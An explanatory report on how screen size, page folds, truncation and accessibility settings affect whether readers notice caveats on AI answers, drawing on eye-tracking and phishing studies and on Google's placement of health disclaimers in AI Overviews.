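# How screen layout and accessibility settings change the harm from errors in AI answers

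## How a wrong answer on a screen leads to harm

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a question, in a chat, on a search page or in a notification. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day and 60 percent read AI summaries of search results. Some of these answers are wrong, and companies often attach a caveat, which is any wording shown with an answer that warns of possible errors or gaps, or advises the reader to check. A caveat with the same wording on every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is a standing notice. Whether anyone sees the caveat in time depends partly on the size of the screen and the letters, where the designer put the words, and whether the reader is looking at the page or listening to it.

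That study audited six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 the researchers put voters' questions to Meta's chatbot, which runs on a model called Muse Spark. Two replies gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, one day after the actual date of November 3.

Suppose a voter reads that date on her phone while planning her week. The date appears in the same type as the correct sentences around it. A standing notice and a link to the state election office are further down. If she sees the notice, opens the link and reads the right date, she loses a minute. If she misses the notice, sees it but doesn't open the link, or opens a page that doesn't make the right date clear, she may arrive at her polling place a day late.

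Limited space on a phone screen can keep a reader from seeing a caveat. The viewport is the part of a page visible on the screen at one moment, and the fold is the lower edge of what is visible before any scrolling. A caveat under a long answer lies below the fold. An ellipsis, a "Show more" button or a box of fixed size can also truncate the text, so that part of it does not appear at all. Text scaling is a device or browser setting that enlarges text, given as a percentage of the default size. A caveat above the fold at 100 percent can end up well below it at 200 percent. The fold hardly matters for a blind voter using a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen, or sends them to a braille display, one item after another. Whether the voter reaches the caveat depends on how many items come before it and when the voter stops.

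Truncation can also turn a correct answer into an error. In 16 percent of the English replies that de la Fuente and colleagues coded, the core of the answer was right but the reply omitted something a voter needed, such as the fact that a person without the required identification may still cast a provisional ballot. A screen that cuts off a complete answer after its first sentence has the same effect.

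### A model borrowed from warning research

Researchers studied a version of this problem long before chatbots, for pesticides, medicine bottles and industrial equipment. In 1999 Michael Wogalter, David DeJoy and Kenneth Laughery proposed the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes its first half as communication, in which a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. The second half takes place in the receiver's mind. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) gives a fuller version, in which the receiver's attention switches to the warning and stays there long enough for them to take it in. Comprehension and memory follow, then beliefs and attitudes, then motivation, and finally behaviour. The surroundings, such as poor lighting or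 other text on the label, can interfere along the way. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used the same sequence to organise the research on workplace warnings.

The model is useful because a block at any stage stops everything after it. A voter who never scrolls to the notice can't be persuaded by it, however well a lawyer drafted it. A voter who reads it and thinks "they all have that" has passed the attention and comprehension stages but stopped at belief.

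For AI answers, behaviour in the model has to be split into two steps, checking the answer and finding the error. Following a good product warning protects people, as when a worker puts on the right mask against fumes, but a caveat on an AI answer can only prompt a check, which may fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes nearly the same division in its review of how people deal with false statements from chatbots. It separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (which a person may attempt without success) and reliance (whether the answer affects the decision).

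### The harm formula

Written as a product, the chain gives:

**expected harm per answer = e × (1 − n·c·k) × a × S**

Here e is the chance that the answer contains an error, and n is the chance that the reader notices a caveat. Of the readers who notice it, c is the share who check the answer, and of those who check, k is the share who find the error. The variable a is the chance that a reader acts on an uncaught error, and S is the severity of the result, in a suitable unit such as money, hours or lost votes. The product n·c·k is the formula's estimate of the catch rate, which is the share of people shown a wrong answer who recognise the error before acting on it. Acting on a wrong AI answer is called overreliance.

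A figure for e exists in the case of voting. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports an October sample, drawn from seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. NPR reported it as 14 percent in November 2026. De la Fuente and colleagues had arrived at 12 percent in English and 18 percent in Spanish four months earlier, with a different set of questions and in ten states that they chose partly because the rules there had recently changed. So e = 0.14 is a reasonable round number for this subject, though not for every product: Gardner's rates on voting questions run from one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. (Anthropic told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, where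 some safeguards may have been inactive; the nonprofit says the web version gave comparable results.)

The values of c and k are guesses for illustration. Suppose 30 percent of people who notice a caveat check the answer (c), and 80 percent of those checks succeed (k). Out of 1,000 answers, 140 contain an error.

| Readers who notice the caveat (n) | Of those, readers who check (c) | Errors caught, of 140 | Errors not caught |
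|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 7 | 133 |
| 80% | 30% | 27 | 113 |
| 100% | 30% | 34 | 106 |
| 80% | 60% | 54 | 86 |

Moving the caveat from a place where one in five readers sees it to a place where four in five do raises the number of errors caught from 7 to 27, with no change to the model or the wording. But 113 errors still get through, and 106 would get through even if every reader saw the caveat. With c and k unchanged, readers can catch at most 24 percent of errors (0.3 × 0.8), however visible the caveat is. Doubling the share of readers who check would catch more errors than making sure every reader sees the caveat.

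Even the gain from 7 to 27 may be an overestimate. The formula holds c fixed as n rises, but people who notice a caveat at the bottom of a page are probably more careful, and so more likely to act on it, than people who notice it only when it is better placed. The size of that difference would have to be measured.

We can also expect c to be low, because most checks find no error. At these values, 240 of the 1,000 readers check their answer and 27 of them find an error, which is about nine checks for each error found. The ratio is 1/(e × k), so it doesn't depend on how many people notice or check. Readers learn from this that checking is mostly a waste of time, and they learn it more strongly when the model is more accurate. At an error rate of 5 percent, it takes 25 checks to find one mistake. Repetition lowers n in a similar way. Wogalter and colleagues describe habituation, the weakening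 of attention to a signal that people see repeatedly without consequence, and an identical line of text under every answer fits that description well.

Layout affects c and k as well as n. A link to a source is easier to check when it sits beside the claim than when it is behind a button, and a missing link makes checking harder still. In replies to leading questions about election controversies, de la Fuente and colleagues found no link in about 3 percent of English answers and one in six Spanish answers. According to Gardner, only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A reader who doesn't know English may follow a link to an English page and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

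Severity varies too much to describe with a single S. Less than half of Gardner's 13.9 percent (5.9 percent of all the voting answers) could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. States United's *AI and Elections*, on how AI platforms answer voters, lists similar harms, including an incomplete application. Some errors are worse. De la Fuente and colleagues repeatedly found answers suggesting that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

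### What the formula leaves out

Some readers spot an error without any caveat. November 4, 2026 was a Wednesday, so a voter who remembers that federal elections fall on a Tuesday will question that date. If u is the share of errors that readers spot unaided, the harm is multiplied by a further (1 − u). With u at 0.2, readers would catch 28 of the 140 errors on their own, and a caveat that 80 percent notice would help them catch about 22 more. The same study also contains errors that readers could not detect from the answer's wording. Every model except Gemini gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, five business days after the election instead of five calendar days, which in November 2026 was two days too late. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on deception in which people seldom questioned whether a statement was true unless prompted, so u is probably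 small wherever the error is plausible.

The formula also treats all uncaught errors alike. A reader who sees a caveat and doesn't check the answer may still hesitate, and so act on it less often than a reader who saw no caveat. If so, the caveat does some good that n·c·k doesn't count. The formula also leaves out false alarms, where a reader rejects or doubts a correct answer. At e = 0.14, 860 of every thousand answers are correct, so a caveat that scared people off good advice could easily do more harm than it prevented.

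The formula also does not cover correct information that gets lost between the model and the reader. In a trial summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. When tested alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 percent, and did no better than a control group using its usual resources.

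### What studies measure

Almost no experiment follows a wrong answer from the screen to the harm it causes. Studies of AI answers and warnings mostly measure one of four outcomes, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Gaze is the outcome closest to n. An eye tracker logs fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot, and researchers have used it to study search pages on phones and on larger screens. A fixation on a caveat shows that the eye landed there, but not that the reader understood the words or cared. Eye tracking is also no use for studying people who listen to a screen reader.

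Trust ratings are common because questionnaires are easy to run, but there is good reason to treat them with caution. Wogalter and colleagues point out that when people rate a warning for hazard, likelihood of injury, severity, their own carefulness and their likelihood of complying, the ratings correlate so strongly that they appear to measure a single thing. "I would comply" may then mean little more than "this looks dangerous". Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), in a study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, found that people enjoyed searching with a language model more than ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

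Advice-taking, meaning whether people follow an answer or choose to use a tool, is a better guide because it is behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Mean bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the demonstration was a fair guide, a try was worth about 45 cents in the first group and 25 in the last, so people seem to have reacted rather weakly to a large difference in quality. However, they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill. The experiment measures reliance on a tool whose errors the researchers had already pointed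 out, so it can't show whether anyone would have caught them.

The catch rate is the share of people who find an error before acting on it. To measure it, researchers have to show people wrong answers without marking them as wrong. Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies, all of which examine reliance, while six look at verification and two at skepticism. Cost is part of the reason for this imbalance. Wogalter and colleagues would ideally test every warning by what people do in real settings, but concede that expense and risk often rule this out. However, it costs little to fake a wrong voting date in a laboratory. A sound test also needs correct answers mixed in with the wrong ones. Pak and colleagues (2025) did this with a difficult quiz and a chatbot assistant, and scored how well people told true answers from false separately from how readily they rejected any answer. The second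 score is needed because a reader who disbelieved everything would have a perfect catch rate.

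## Where people look on search result pages, on large and small screens

For most AI answers, nobody has measured n, the chance that a reader notices a caveat. The nearest evidence comes from eye-tracking research, much of it on search result pages. An eye tracker uses a camera to work out, many times a second, where on a screen a person is looking. Software then sorts the readings into fixations, when the eye stays nearly still, and saccades, the sudden jumps between them. The recordings behind *AdSight* (2025), which measured attention to search advertisements, list the time, page position and duration of every fixation. To measure how long someone looked at a particular search result, a researcher draws a box around it and adds up the durations of the fixations inside.

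*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) required an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.8 degrees from the tracker before a participant could start. At the study's viewing distance of 65 centimetres, that is an error of 6 to 9 millimetres on the screen, which is more than the height of a line of small print. Such a tracker can show that someone looked at the lower end of an answer, but it can't reliably show whether they looked at the one-line notice there or at the sentence above it.

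A long look is also ambiguous, because it can mean interest or difficulty. In 2014 Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues ran the first eye-tracking study of search on phones, *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search*. Participants kept an information panel on the screen for longer when it didn't answer their question (5.4 seconds) than when it did (4.0 seconds), presumably because they had to read the whole panel to find that out.

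### An AI answer at the top of the page

At the end of 2025, Allawati and colleagues ran an eye-tracking study of search pages with an AI answer, and they knew of no earlier one. In a Melbourne laboratory, 36 participants each did ten search tasks. For each task, they read a short scenario, such as wanting to know how much the average American gives to charity, and then clicked a link that ran a ready-made query. The link opened a copy of a Google results page on a desktop screen, with an AI Overview (Google's AI answer to the query) above ten ordinary links. Participants could open the links and had no time limit.

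Participants spent an average of 45.7 seconds of fixation time on each page. They spent 27.3 seconds (59 percent) of this on the overview and 14.8 seconds on all ten links together, although the links covered 2.7 times the area and contained 2.8 times as many words. That is 170 milliseconds per word for the overview, 100 for the first link and 34 for the list as a whole. Getting through every word of the overview in that time would mean reading about 350 words a minute, which is fast for careful reading, so they probably skimmed some of it. At 34 milliseconds a word, they were only picking things out of the list.

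The figures for the parts of the page above and below the fold are the most useful for deciding where to place caveats. On average, 44 percent of the page was above the fold, meaning visible without scrolling. Over all ten tasks, the average participant looked at that part for 339.81 seconds and at the part below it for 82.15 seconds.

| Part of the page | Share of page length | Fixation time, ten tasks | Share of fixation time | Time share ÷ length share |
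|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the fold | 44% | 340 s | 81% | 1.83 |
| Below the fold | 56% | 82 s | 19% | 0.35 |

A centimetre of page above the fold received about five times as much attention as a centimetre below it (1.83 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 5.2). The visible share varied between 38 and 49 percent across the ten pages. Repeating the calculation with those two extremes gives ratios of 6.7 and 4.3, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the exact position of the fold.

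The ratio compares viewing time, while n is about people, so it does not mean that a caveat below the fold is five times less likely to be seen. Participants made fewer fixations below the fold (roughly 350 against 1,470), but fixations lasted equally long on both sides of it (232 milliseconds). Time spent below the fold also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 65 seconds against a mean of 82, so some must have spent very little time there and others several minutes. For anything below the fold, n would be close to zero for the first group and might be quite high for the second.

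Part of the fivefold difference is also due to the overview itself, which sat at the top and was what people had come to read. If the overview took up a quarter of the page and lay entirely above the fold, then roughly 7 of the 34 seconds each participant spent above the fold on a typical page went to the other things there, which made up about a fifth of the page. Per centimetre, those things got only two or three times as much attention as the part below the fold. Allawati and colleagues also doubt that position explains everything. They cite an earlier desktop study by Buscher and colleagues, in which people looked most at the first ordinary result even though advertisements sat above it. They suspect that their own participants looked at the overview because it interested them.

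If that is right, readers may overlook a caveat that stands apart from the answer, because interest in the answer doesn't draw their attention to nearby text. They are somewhat more likely to notice a caveat inside the answer's own sentences.

The links, where a doubtful reader would go to check the answer, drew less attention. The first link received 9 percent of fixation time. Allawati and colleagues compare this with a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, in which the first link received 31 percent on a page with no answer at the top and 20 percent on a page with one short answer. The studies used different interfaces and participants, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop fits the idea that a fuller answer at the top leaves less attention for everything else.

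Participants also wrote about trust, and their comments are hard to reconcile with how they looked at the page. Of the 33 who answered, 15 trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the AI Overview more, and 6 were undecided. Eight said that AI summaries need checking, and some of those eight said they had used the ordinary results to confirm the overview. So some of the 15 seconds spent on the links went to checking, though Allawati and colleagues did not record whether anyone found a mistake that way. Four people complained that the overview cited no sources, but the researchers had removed the source links because they didn't work with the eye-tracking equipment. On the real page, readers can click from the overview to a source, so they might divide their attention differently.

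Several other choices limit how widely the results apply. The researchers excluded questions about health, medicine and politics, where errors do the most harm and Google sometimes adds a warning. They accepted only people with normal vision, with or without glasses. About three quarters of the participants were under 29, and all had a university degree. Participants could not rephrase their queries. The study therefore describes how mostly young, well-educated people with good eyesight read a desktop page when little was at stake. I would expect a worried patient to scroll further, but these data can't show it.

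### The phone screen

Lagun and colleagues recruited 30 people aged 18 to 65 and discarded data from six because the eye tracker did not calibrate properly. The remaining 24 answered simple questions, such as the length of the Golden Gate Bridge, from prepared result pages on a phone with a screen under five inches. Almost 70 percent of their attention fell on the top half of the screen and only 14 percent on the bottom third. The pattern held individually for 20 of the 24. Per centimetre of screen height, the top half received about 3.3 times as much attention as the bottom third.

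The desktop fold calculation concerns parts of a page, while these figures concern parts of a screen, whatever text is there at the time. People seem to scroll until what they want to read is in the upper half of the screen, so text at the bottom is mostly text they haven't reached yet. A caveat at the end of an answer moves up into the well-read area if the reader keeps scrolling, but a notice fixed to the bottom edge of the screen, where chat apps often put one, stays where it is. The point about fixed notices is an inference, since the pages in this study had none.

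On a desktop, attention usually declines from the first result downwards, but on the phone, people looked longer at the second result than at the first. Lagun and colleagues think this happens because phone users scroll a little at a time. The second result then stays in view across several scroll positions, and people keep looking at it until its lower part appears. If they are right, people may look longest at a spot slightly below the top of a phone page.

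The same experiment, which was about customer satisfaction, compared pages whose answer box answered the participant's question with pages whose box was on the right topic but didn't answer it. For short instant answers, such as a share price, results below the box took up 32 percent of on-screen time when the box answered the question and 56 percent when it didn't. People scrolled on when they could tell they didn't have an answer yet. But a wrong AI answer, such as "November 4" for the date of an election, can look as complete as a correct one, so readers who believe it would probably stop there and miss any caveat further down the page. The experiment didn't include false answers, so this is an inference from its results.

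The time a result spends on the screen also only partly predicts how long people look at it. The researchers compared a software log of which parts of the page were on the screen with the gaze data. Each result's share of total on-screen time correlated at 0.69 with its share of total gaze time. That is strong for this kind of data, but on-screen time still accounts for only about half of the variation in gaze (0.69 squared is 0.48). A useful information panel was on the screen for 4.0 seconds on average, and the tracker recorded 0.64 seconds of fixation on it. The gaze figures were noisy, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, a company can't prove that anyone looked at its caveat just by showing that it appeared on the screen.

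Sachse (2019), in *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search*, showed 31 people result pages on a phone with snippets (the short extracts under each link) of one, three or five lines. The fold, the bottom edge of the screen before scrolling, strongly influenced how people scrolled and which results they looked at, and Sachse concludes that it matters more on phones than on desktops. One-line snippets gave people too little information and made their searches worse. Five-line snippets helped people looking for a particular website but hurt those looking for information. Extra text on a phone pushes other content below the fold, so a long caveat above an AI answer would push the answer down.

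Kim (2017), in *Understanding search behaviour on mobile devices*, compared scrolling with turning pages sideways, as in a book. Participants found the correct answer faster by turning pages, especially when it lay below the fold, although they were more used to scrolling. Those who scrolled also showed less interest in lower results, even relevant ones. The same text can therefore be easier or harder to find on the same phone, so some of the apparent effect of screen size is probably an effect of scrolling, which a designer can change.

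### The same people on both devices

To isolate the effect of the screen, researchers have to test the same people, or comparable groups, on phones and desktops. The largest eye-tracking study to do this is Schultheiß and Lewandowski's *How users' knowledge of advertisements influences their viewing and selection behavior* (2021). In it, 100 people in Hamburg, aged 18 to 75 and half of them students, completed ten search tasks on each device. Text advertisements at the top of the page drew 32.4 percent of all fixations on the phone and 24.2 percent on the desktop. The researchers attribute the difference to the phone showing only advertisements until the participant scrolled.

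The extra attention went to the first advertisement, which people were significantly more likely to look at on the phone than on the desktop. They were significantly more likely to look at the third one on the desktop, where they could see it without scrolling. On a small screen, people look more at whatever comes first and less at what follows, so a caveat may do better on a phone than on a desktop if it is at the very top, and worse if it is lower down.

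Participants looked at the advertisements below the ten results in only 2.5 to 8.6 percent of cases. This is the closest figure in any of these studies to n, because it measures whether people looked at all rather than their share of viewing time. If readers noticed a caveat at the end of a long page no more often, then with the earlier guesses for c and k, it would help them catch between one and three of the 140 errors in a thousand answers. People may have learned to ignore advertisements in particular, but they may also have missed these because they didn't scroll to the bottom.

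The difference in gaze didn't lead to a clear difference in clicks. Top advertisements received about 13 percent of clicks on the phone and 10.2 percent on the desktop, and there was no significant difference between the devices in any of the tests on individual advertisements. After the search tasks, participants answered questions about how Google earns its money and tried to mark the advertisements on sample pages. Those with lower scores clicked on advertisements more often, although the correlation was weak (−0.196). The scores had no significant relation to how often people looked at the advertisements. In earlier work that Schultheiß and Lewandowski cite, users who couldn't tell advertisements from ordinary results clicked on the first advertisement twice as often as users who could.

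An advertising label resembles a caveat, since both are a few words that should change how a reader interprets the text beside them. Here, many people looked at the labelled advertisement, but the label had no effect on them. In the warning model, this failure came after the attention stage.

### Finding the right answer on a small screen

For ordinary searches, the evidence suggests that people don't get more things wrong on phones, even if phones make reading harder. Kim, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Eye-tracking analysis of user behavior and performance in web search*, tested 32 people on a desktop-sized and a phone-sized screen. According to ASIS&T's *Screen Size Matters*, one task was to find the number of spikes in the crown of the Statue of Liberty. Across 640 searches, people had more difficulty extracting information on the small screen and scanned it more narrowly. But the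 time they spent on the result pages and the accuracy of their answers did not differ significantly between the two screens.

The following year Kim, Thomas and colleagues, in *Understanding Eye Movements on Mobile Devices for Better Presentation of Search Results*, compared three sizes of phone screen (3.6, 4.7 and 5.5 inches, according to Kim's thesis). Again they found no significant difference in efficiency, though people scrolled more on the smallest screen and liked it least.

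A study of 32 people can miss a small difference in accuracy, so "not significant" shouldn't be read as "none". The larger problem is that the study's task differs from catching a false statement. The number of spikes has one right answer, and people know when they haven't found it yet, so they can make up for a cramped screen by trying a little harder. To catch a false statement, a reader has to start looking for a problem when nothing on the screen suggests one. Good performance on the first task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the second.

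### Spotting deception on phones and desktops

No study here showed people wrong AI answers on both large and small screens and counted how many noticed the errors. The closest substitutes are experiments on disguised advertising, false news and phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender such as a bank to get people to click a link or give up a password.

The oldest figures come from the security company Trusteer, which reported in January 2011 that phone users were three times as likely as desktop users to enter their login details on a phishing site. Dark Reading's *New research finds eight times more iPhone users going to phishing sites* quotes the company's explanation that a small screen and address bar hide the clues. Route Fifty (2011) gives the example of a phone that cuts a web address short and may show only "www.acmebank.com", when the hidden remainder would reveal that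 the page belongs to someone else. This explanation is plausible, but the threefold figure is weak evidence for it. Trusteer also found eight iPhone users on phishing sites for every BlackBerry user, although it judged such sites equally hard to spot on either phone. That difference must then have come from who owned which phone and what they did with it, and the same could be true of the difference between phones and desktops.

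Random assignment deals with that problem, and when researchers used it, the result reversed. Ilany-Tzur and Fink, in *Device and risk-avoidance behavior in the context of cybersecurity phishing attacks* (2025), first analysed about 500,000 web requests from household networks and found that phones were less likely than PCs to open unsafe addresses. They then ran two online experiments that randomly assigned participants to a phone or a PC. ChannelNews' *Mobile Users Less Likely to Fall for Phishing Scams* describes 257 participants, half on each device, who saw a simulated attack. Across the two experiments, phone users were less likely to click the link in a phishing-like message, but only when the link looked less risky. Both groups avoided very risky-looking links about equally.

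Ilany-Tzur and Fink attribute this to the greater effort of judging a risk on a small screen, which leads people on phones to give up on judging more often and stay away. They don't think phone users are better at spotting fraud. Their explanation would account for why the difference disappeared for the most suspicious links, which desktop users avoided too. It also means that phone users' success is partly due to general reluctance. To separate that reluctance from detection, an experiment needs to mix genuine messages with false ones, as in the chatbot quiz by Pak and colleagues.

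In *Holding your hand on the danger button*, Dixon, Nicholson and colleagues had 21 young adults judge emails on both a phone and a desktop. Participants were poor at spotting phishing emails on the phone, and the researchers thought this was because they didn't know where the phone keeps safety information, such as the sender's full address. With 21 participants, the study is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it. It suggests that people can miss clues on a phone that they would use if they knew where to tap.

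The evidence on false news is thinner. Liao, Wang, Chen and Sundar ran two online experiments on whether people are less vigilant on phones. According to New Atlas, participants in the second experiment gave false news less time and attention on phones, but how credible they found it didn't differ significantly between devices. *Living at the speed of mobile* found something similar for social media news posts in general. Its 64 participants spent less time on the posts on a phone than participants in a 2018 study had spent on a desktop, with no significant difference in whether they intended to click or share. Comparing two separate studies gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to devices.

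The clearest evidence that phones make a printed label less effective comes from advertising that imitates news. Amazeen (2021), in *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era*, showed people a paid advertisement that looked like a news article, with a label naming Bank of America or Ben & Jerry's as the sponsor. Amazeen told some of them to read carefully because they would be asked questions, including one about the source. Others could read for as long as it interested them. In a pilot study people used whichever device they liked, and in the main experiment Amazeen assigned them at random to a phone or a desktop computer. People on phones were less likely to recognise the advertisement. Careful readers did better than casual ones, but reading carefully didn't make up for the disadvantage of using a phone.

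A label on an advertisement that resembles journalism is similar to a caveat on an AI answer, because the reader has to take it in and judge the text differently. Amazeen cites earlier research in which fewer than one person in four could tell such advertisements from journalism, so desktop readers often miss them too. Catching an error is harder still, because the label identifies the advertisement, whereas a caveat only tells the reader that there might be an error.

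### What changes with the screen

Screen size changes what people see first and how much they see without scrolling. Schultheiß and Lewandowski showed this by testing the same people on large and small screens, and it is the firmest of these results. In Amazeen's experiment, fewer people on phones recognised a labelled advertisement. That is a measured effect on understanding, but it comes from one experiment on one kind of label. Nobody has shown that smaller screens make people less accurate in ordinary fact-finding.

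Judging from where people look, phone readers probably miss more caveats placed after a long answer, because such a caveat is further below the first screen and few people look at the end of a page. They would then probably catch fewer errors. But each step adds uncertainty, and the advertising data show that attention and action can be only loosely connected.

Phones could matter most through their effect on clicking, but the evidence on clicking is also the easiest to misread. Ilany-Tzur and Fink's participants protected themselves from phishing by ignoring the link. With a wrong AI answer, readers who do nothing keep the error, and they need to click through to a source to have a chance of finding it. If phone users are generally more reluctant to click, that would protect them from phishing but lower c, the share of readers who check, so they would catch fewer errors even where the caveat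 is in plain view.

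## Google's health warnings below the "Show more" button

Google shows a caveat with AI Overviews about health. In early 2026, readers could see it only if they opened the full overview and went to the end of the text. The Guardian, a British newspaper, reported this in February, a month after reporting errors in the overviews.

The report on errors appeared on 2 January, according to the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). The newspaper ran health searches and asked charities and medical experts to review the overviews that came up. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*, a trade-press account of the investigation, gives several of their objections. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Specialists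 cited in Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) said it was the opposite of standard advice. Another overview listed a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said some overviews about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

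The error about liver tests is harder to spot. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* describes overviews that gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A range that is right for some people could be wrong for the reader. A woman whose result is too high for her could find it inside the range shown and conclude she is healthy.

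Google told the Guardian that the "vast majority" of overviews were factual and helpful, and that they were about as accurate as its other search features. It said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that from what it could assess, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. By 11 January it had removed the overviews for two questions about the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. Gizmodo (2026), a technology news site, confirmed that neither search still produced an overview, though many other medical searches did.

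### The way to the disclaimer

In February, Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google showed no disclaimer when readers first saw medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the article, readers had to click "Show more" and go past all the additional text to reach the disclaimer, which was in smaller and lighter type. It began "This is for informational purposes only", recommended a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and ended "AI responses may include mistakes". Google did not deny that the disclaimer was placed there or that its type was smaller and lighter.

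Clicking "Show more" takes about a second, but readers first have to decide that the visible summary isn't enough. Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from opening the rest. The woman with the liver result already has an answer, so she has no reason to click. The phone experiment by Lagun and colleagues suggests that readers stop once an answer looks complete. If so, a wrong overview that looks complete will get fewer clicks on "Show more" than a vague one, and its readers will be less likely to see the disclaimer even though they need it more.

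The warning comes after the text that "Show more" adds. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, counted an average of 13 factual claims in a fully opened overview. The overviews in the Melbourne eye-tracking study had about 160 words (estimated from 27.3 seconds of fixation at 170 milliseconds a word), which would take about 40 seconds to read carefully. Readers who opened the overview for one detail, such as which foods to eat, can stop as soon as they find it. Those who reach the end still have to notice the warning, a pale line of small print in a part of the page that people look at much less than the top.

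The order of the disclaimer's three sentences is another obstacle. Only the last concerns errors made by AI. The first two could appear on any health website, so a reader may take them for standard legal text and stop before the last.

The chance n that a reader notices the disclaimer is the product of three shares: the readers who click "Show more", those among them who reach the end, and those at the end who notice the disclaimer. If these shares are 30, 50 and 50 percent, n is 7.5 percent. With the earlier guesses for c and k (30 and 80 percent), the disclaimer would help readers catch about 2 percent of errors. A disclaimer at the top that 80 percent of readers noticed would help them catch about 19 percent. All these inputs are guesses, though Google could probably work out from its records how many readers click "Show more" and how many of those reach the end.

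Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, asked for a disclaimer right at the top, in the same size of type as everything else. Readers could then see it without tapping "Show more" or taking any other step. It is uncertain how much this would help, because there seems to be no published experiment that moves Google's disclaimer and counts the errors readers catch. Xu and colleagues, who examined thousands of overviews, say they did not study what users do with them.

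### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson told the Guardian it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional medical advice. The spokesperson said overviews have "a clear disclaimer" and frequently mention seeking medical attention within the summary itself, "when appropriate".

This argument has merit because advice in the summary appears in ordinary type, without a click, in the part of the page where readers spend most of their time. Following the advice would also correct many errors. A pancreatic cancer patient who asks her dietitian about fat will get the right answer even if she doesn't suspect the overview is wrong.

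However, such advice often depends on the facts around it. An overview may recommend seeing a doctor if the results fall outside the normal range, but if that range is wrong for the reader, a woman whose abnormal result falls inside it would have no reason to go. A patient already in treatment has a doctor and may think a line about medical attention refers to her illness. To question the tip about fat, she needs to know that it may be wrong.

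Google had earlier said that overviews would tell people when it was important to seek expert advice or "to verify the information presented". The spokesperson's reply was about expert advice. The general warning that AI makes mistakes, which is relevant to verification, was in the disclaimer behind the "Show more" button.

The reply also gives no figure for "frequently". Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that Hu and colleagues (2025) found overviews on 84 percent of result pages for searches about baby care and pregnancy, and that these overviews often lacked medical safeguards or warnings. The study covers one subject, and Google may have changed its overviews since, but the findings don't fit the reply well.

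In January, Google complained about incomplete screenshots but didn't say what was missing from them. The February report raises the possibility that it was the text behind "Show more". If so, the screenshots showed what readers saw when they didn't click.

Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Guardian that disclaimers interrupt readers' automatic trust and make them think more critically. That is plausible, but the Guardian tested only what was on the page, not how disclaimers affect readers' behaviour.

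### How often overviews appear

Published estimates of how often Google shows an overview range from 8 to 84 percent, mostly because researchers ran different searches.

| Source | Searches | Date | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | All Google searches by a panel of 900 US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 queries that real users had typed | December 2025 | 51.5% |
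| Grossman and colleagues | Trending topics | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Those of the trending queries that were questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Those of the trending queries about health | March–April 2026 | 26.6% |

The second and third rows come from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which also found that overviews appeared far less often on topics that had started trending in the previous five days than on older ones. A sample of trending searches therefore gives a low estimate of how often overviews appear in ordinary use. In the sample of Xu and colleagues, 64.7 percent of queries that began with a question word produced an overview, compared with 9.5 percent of other queries. Of 35 queries beginning with "can", 34 produced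 one.

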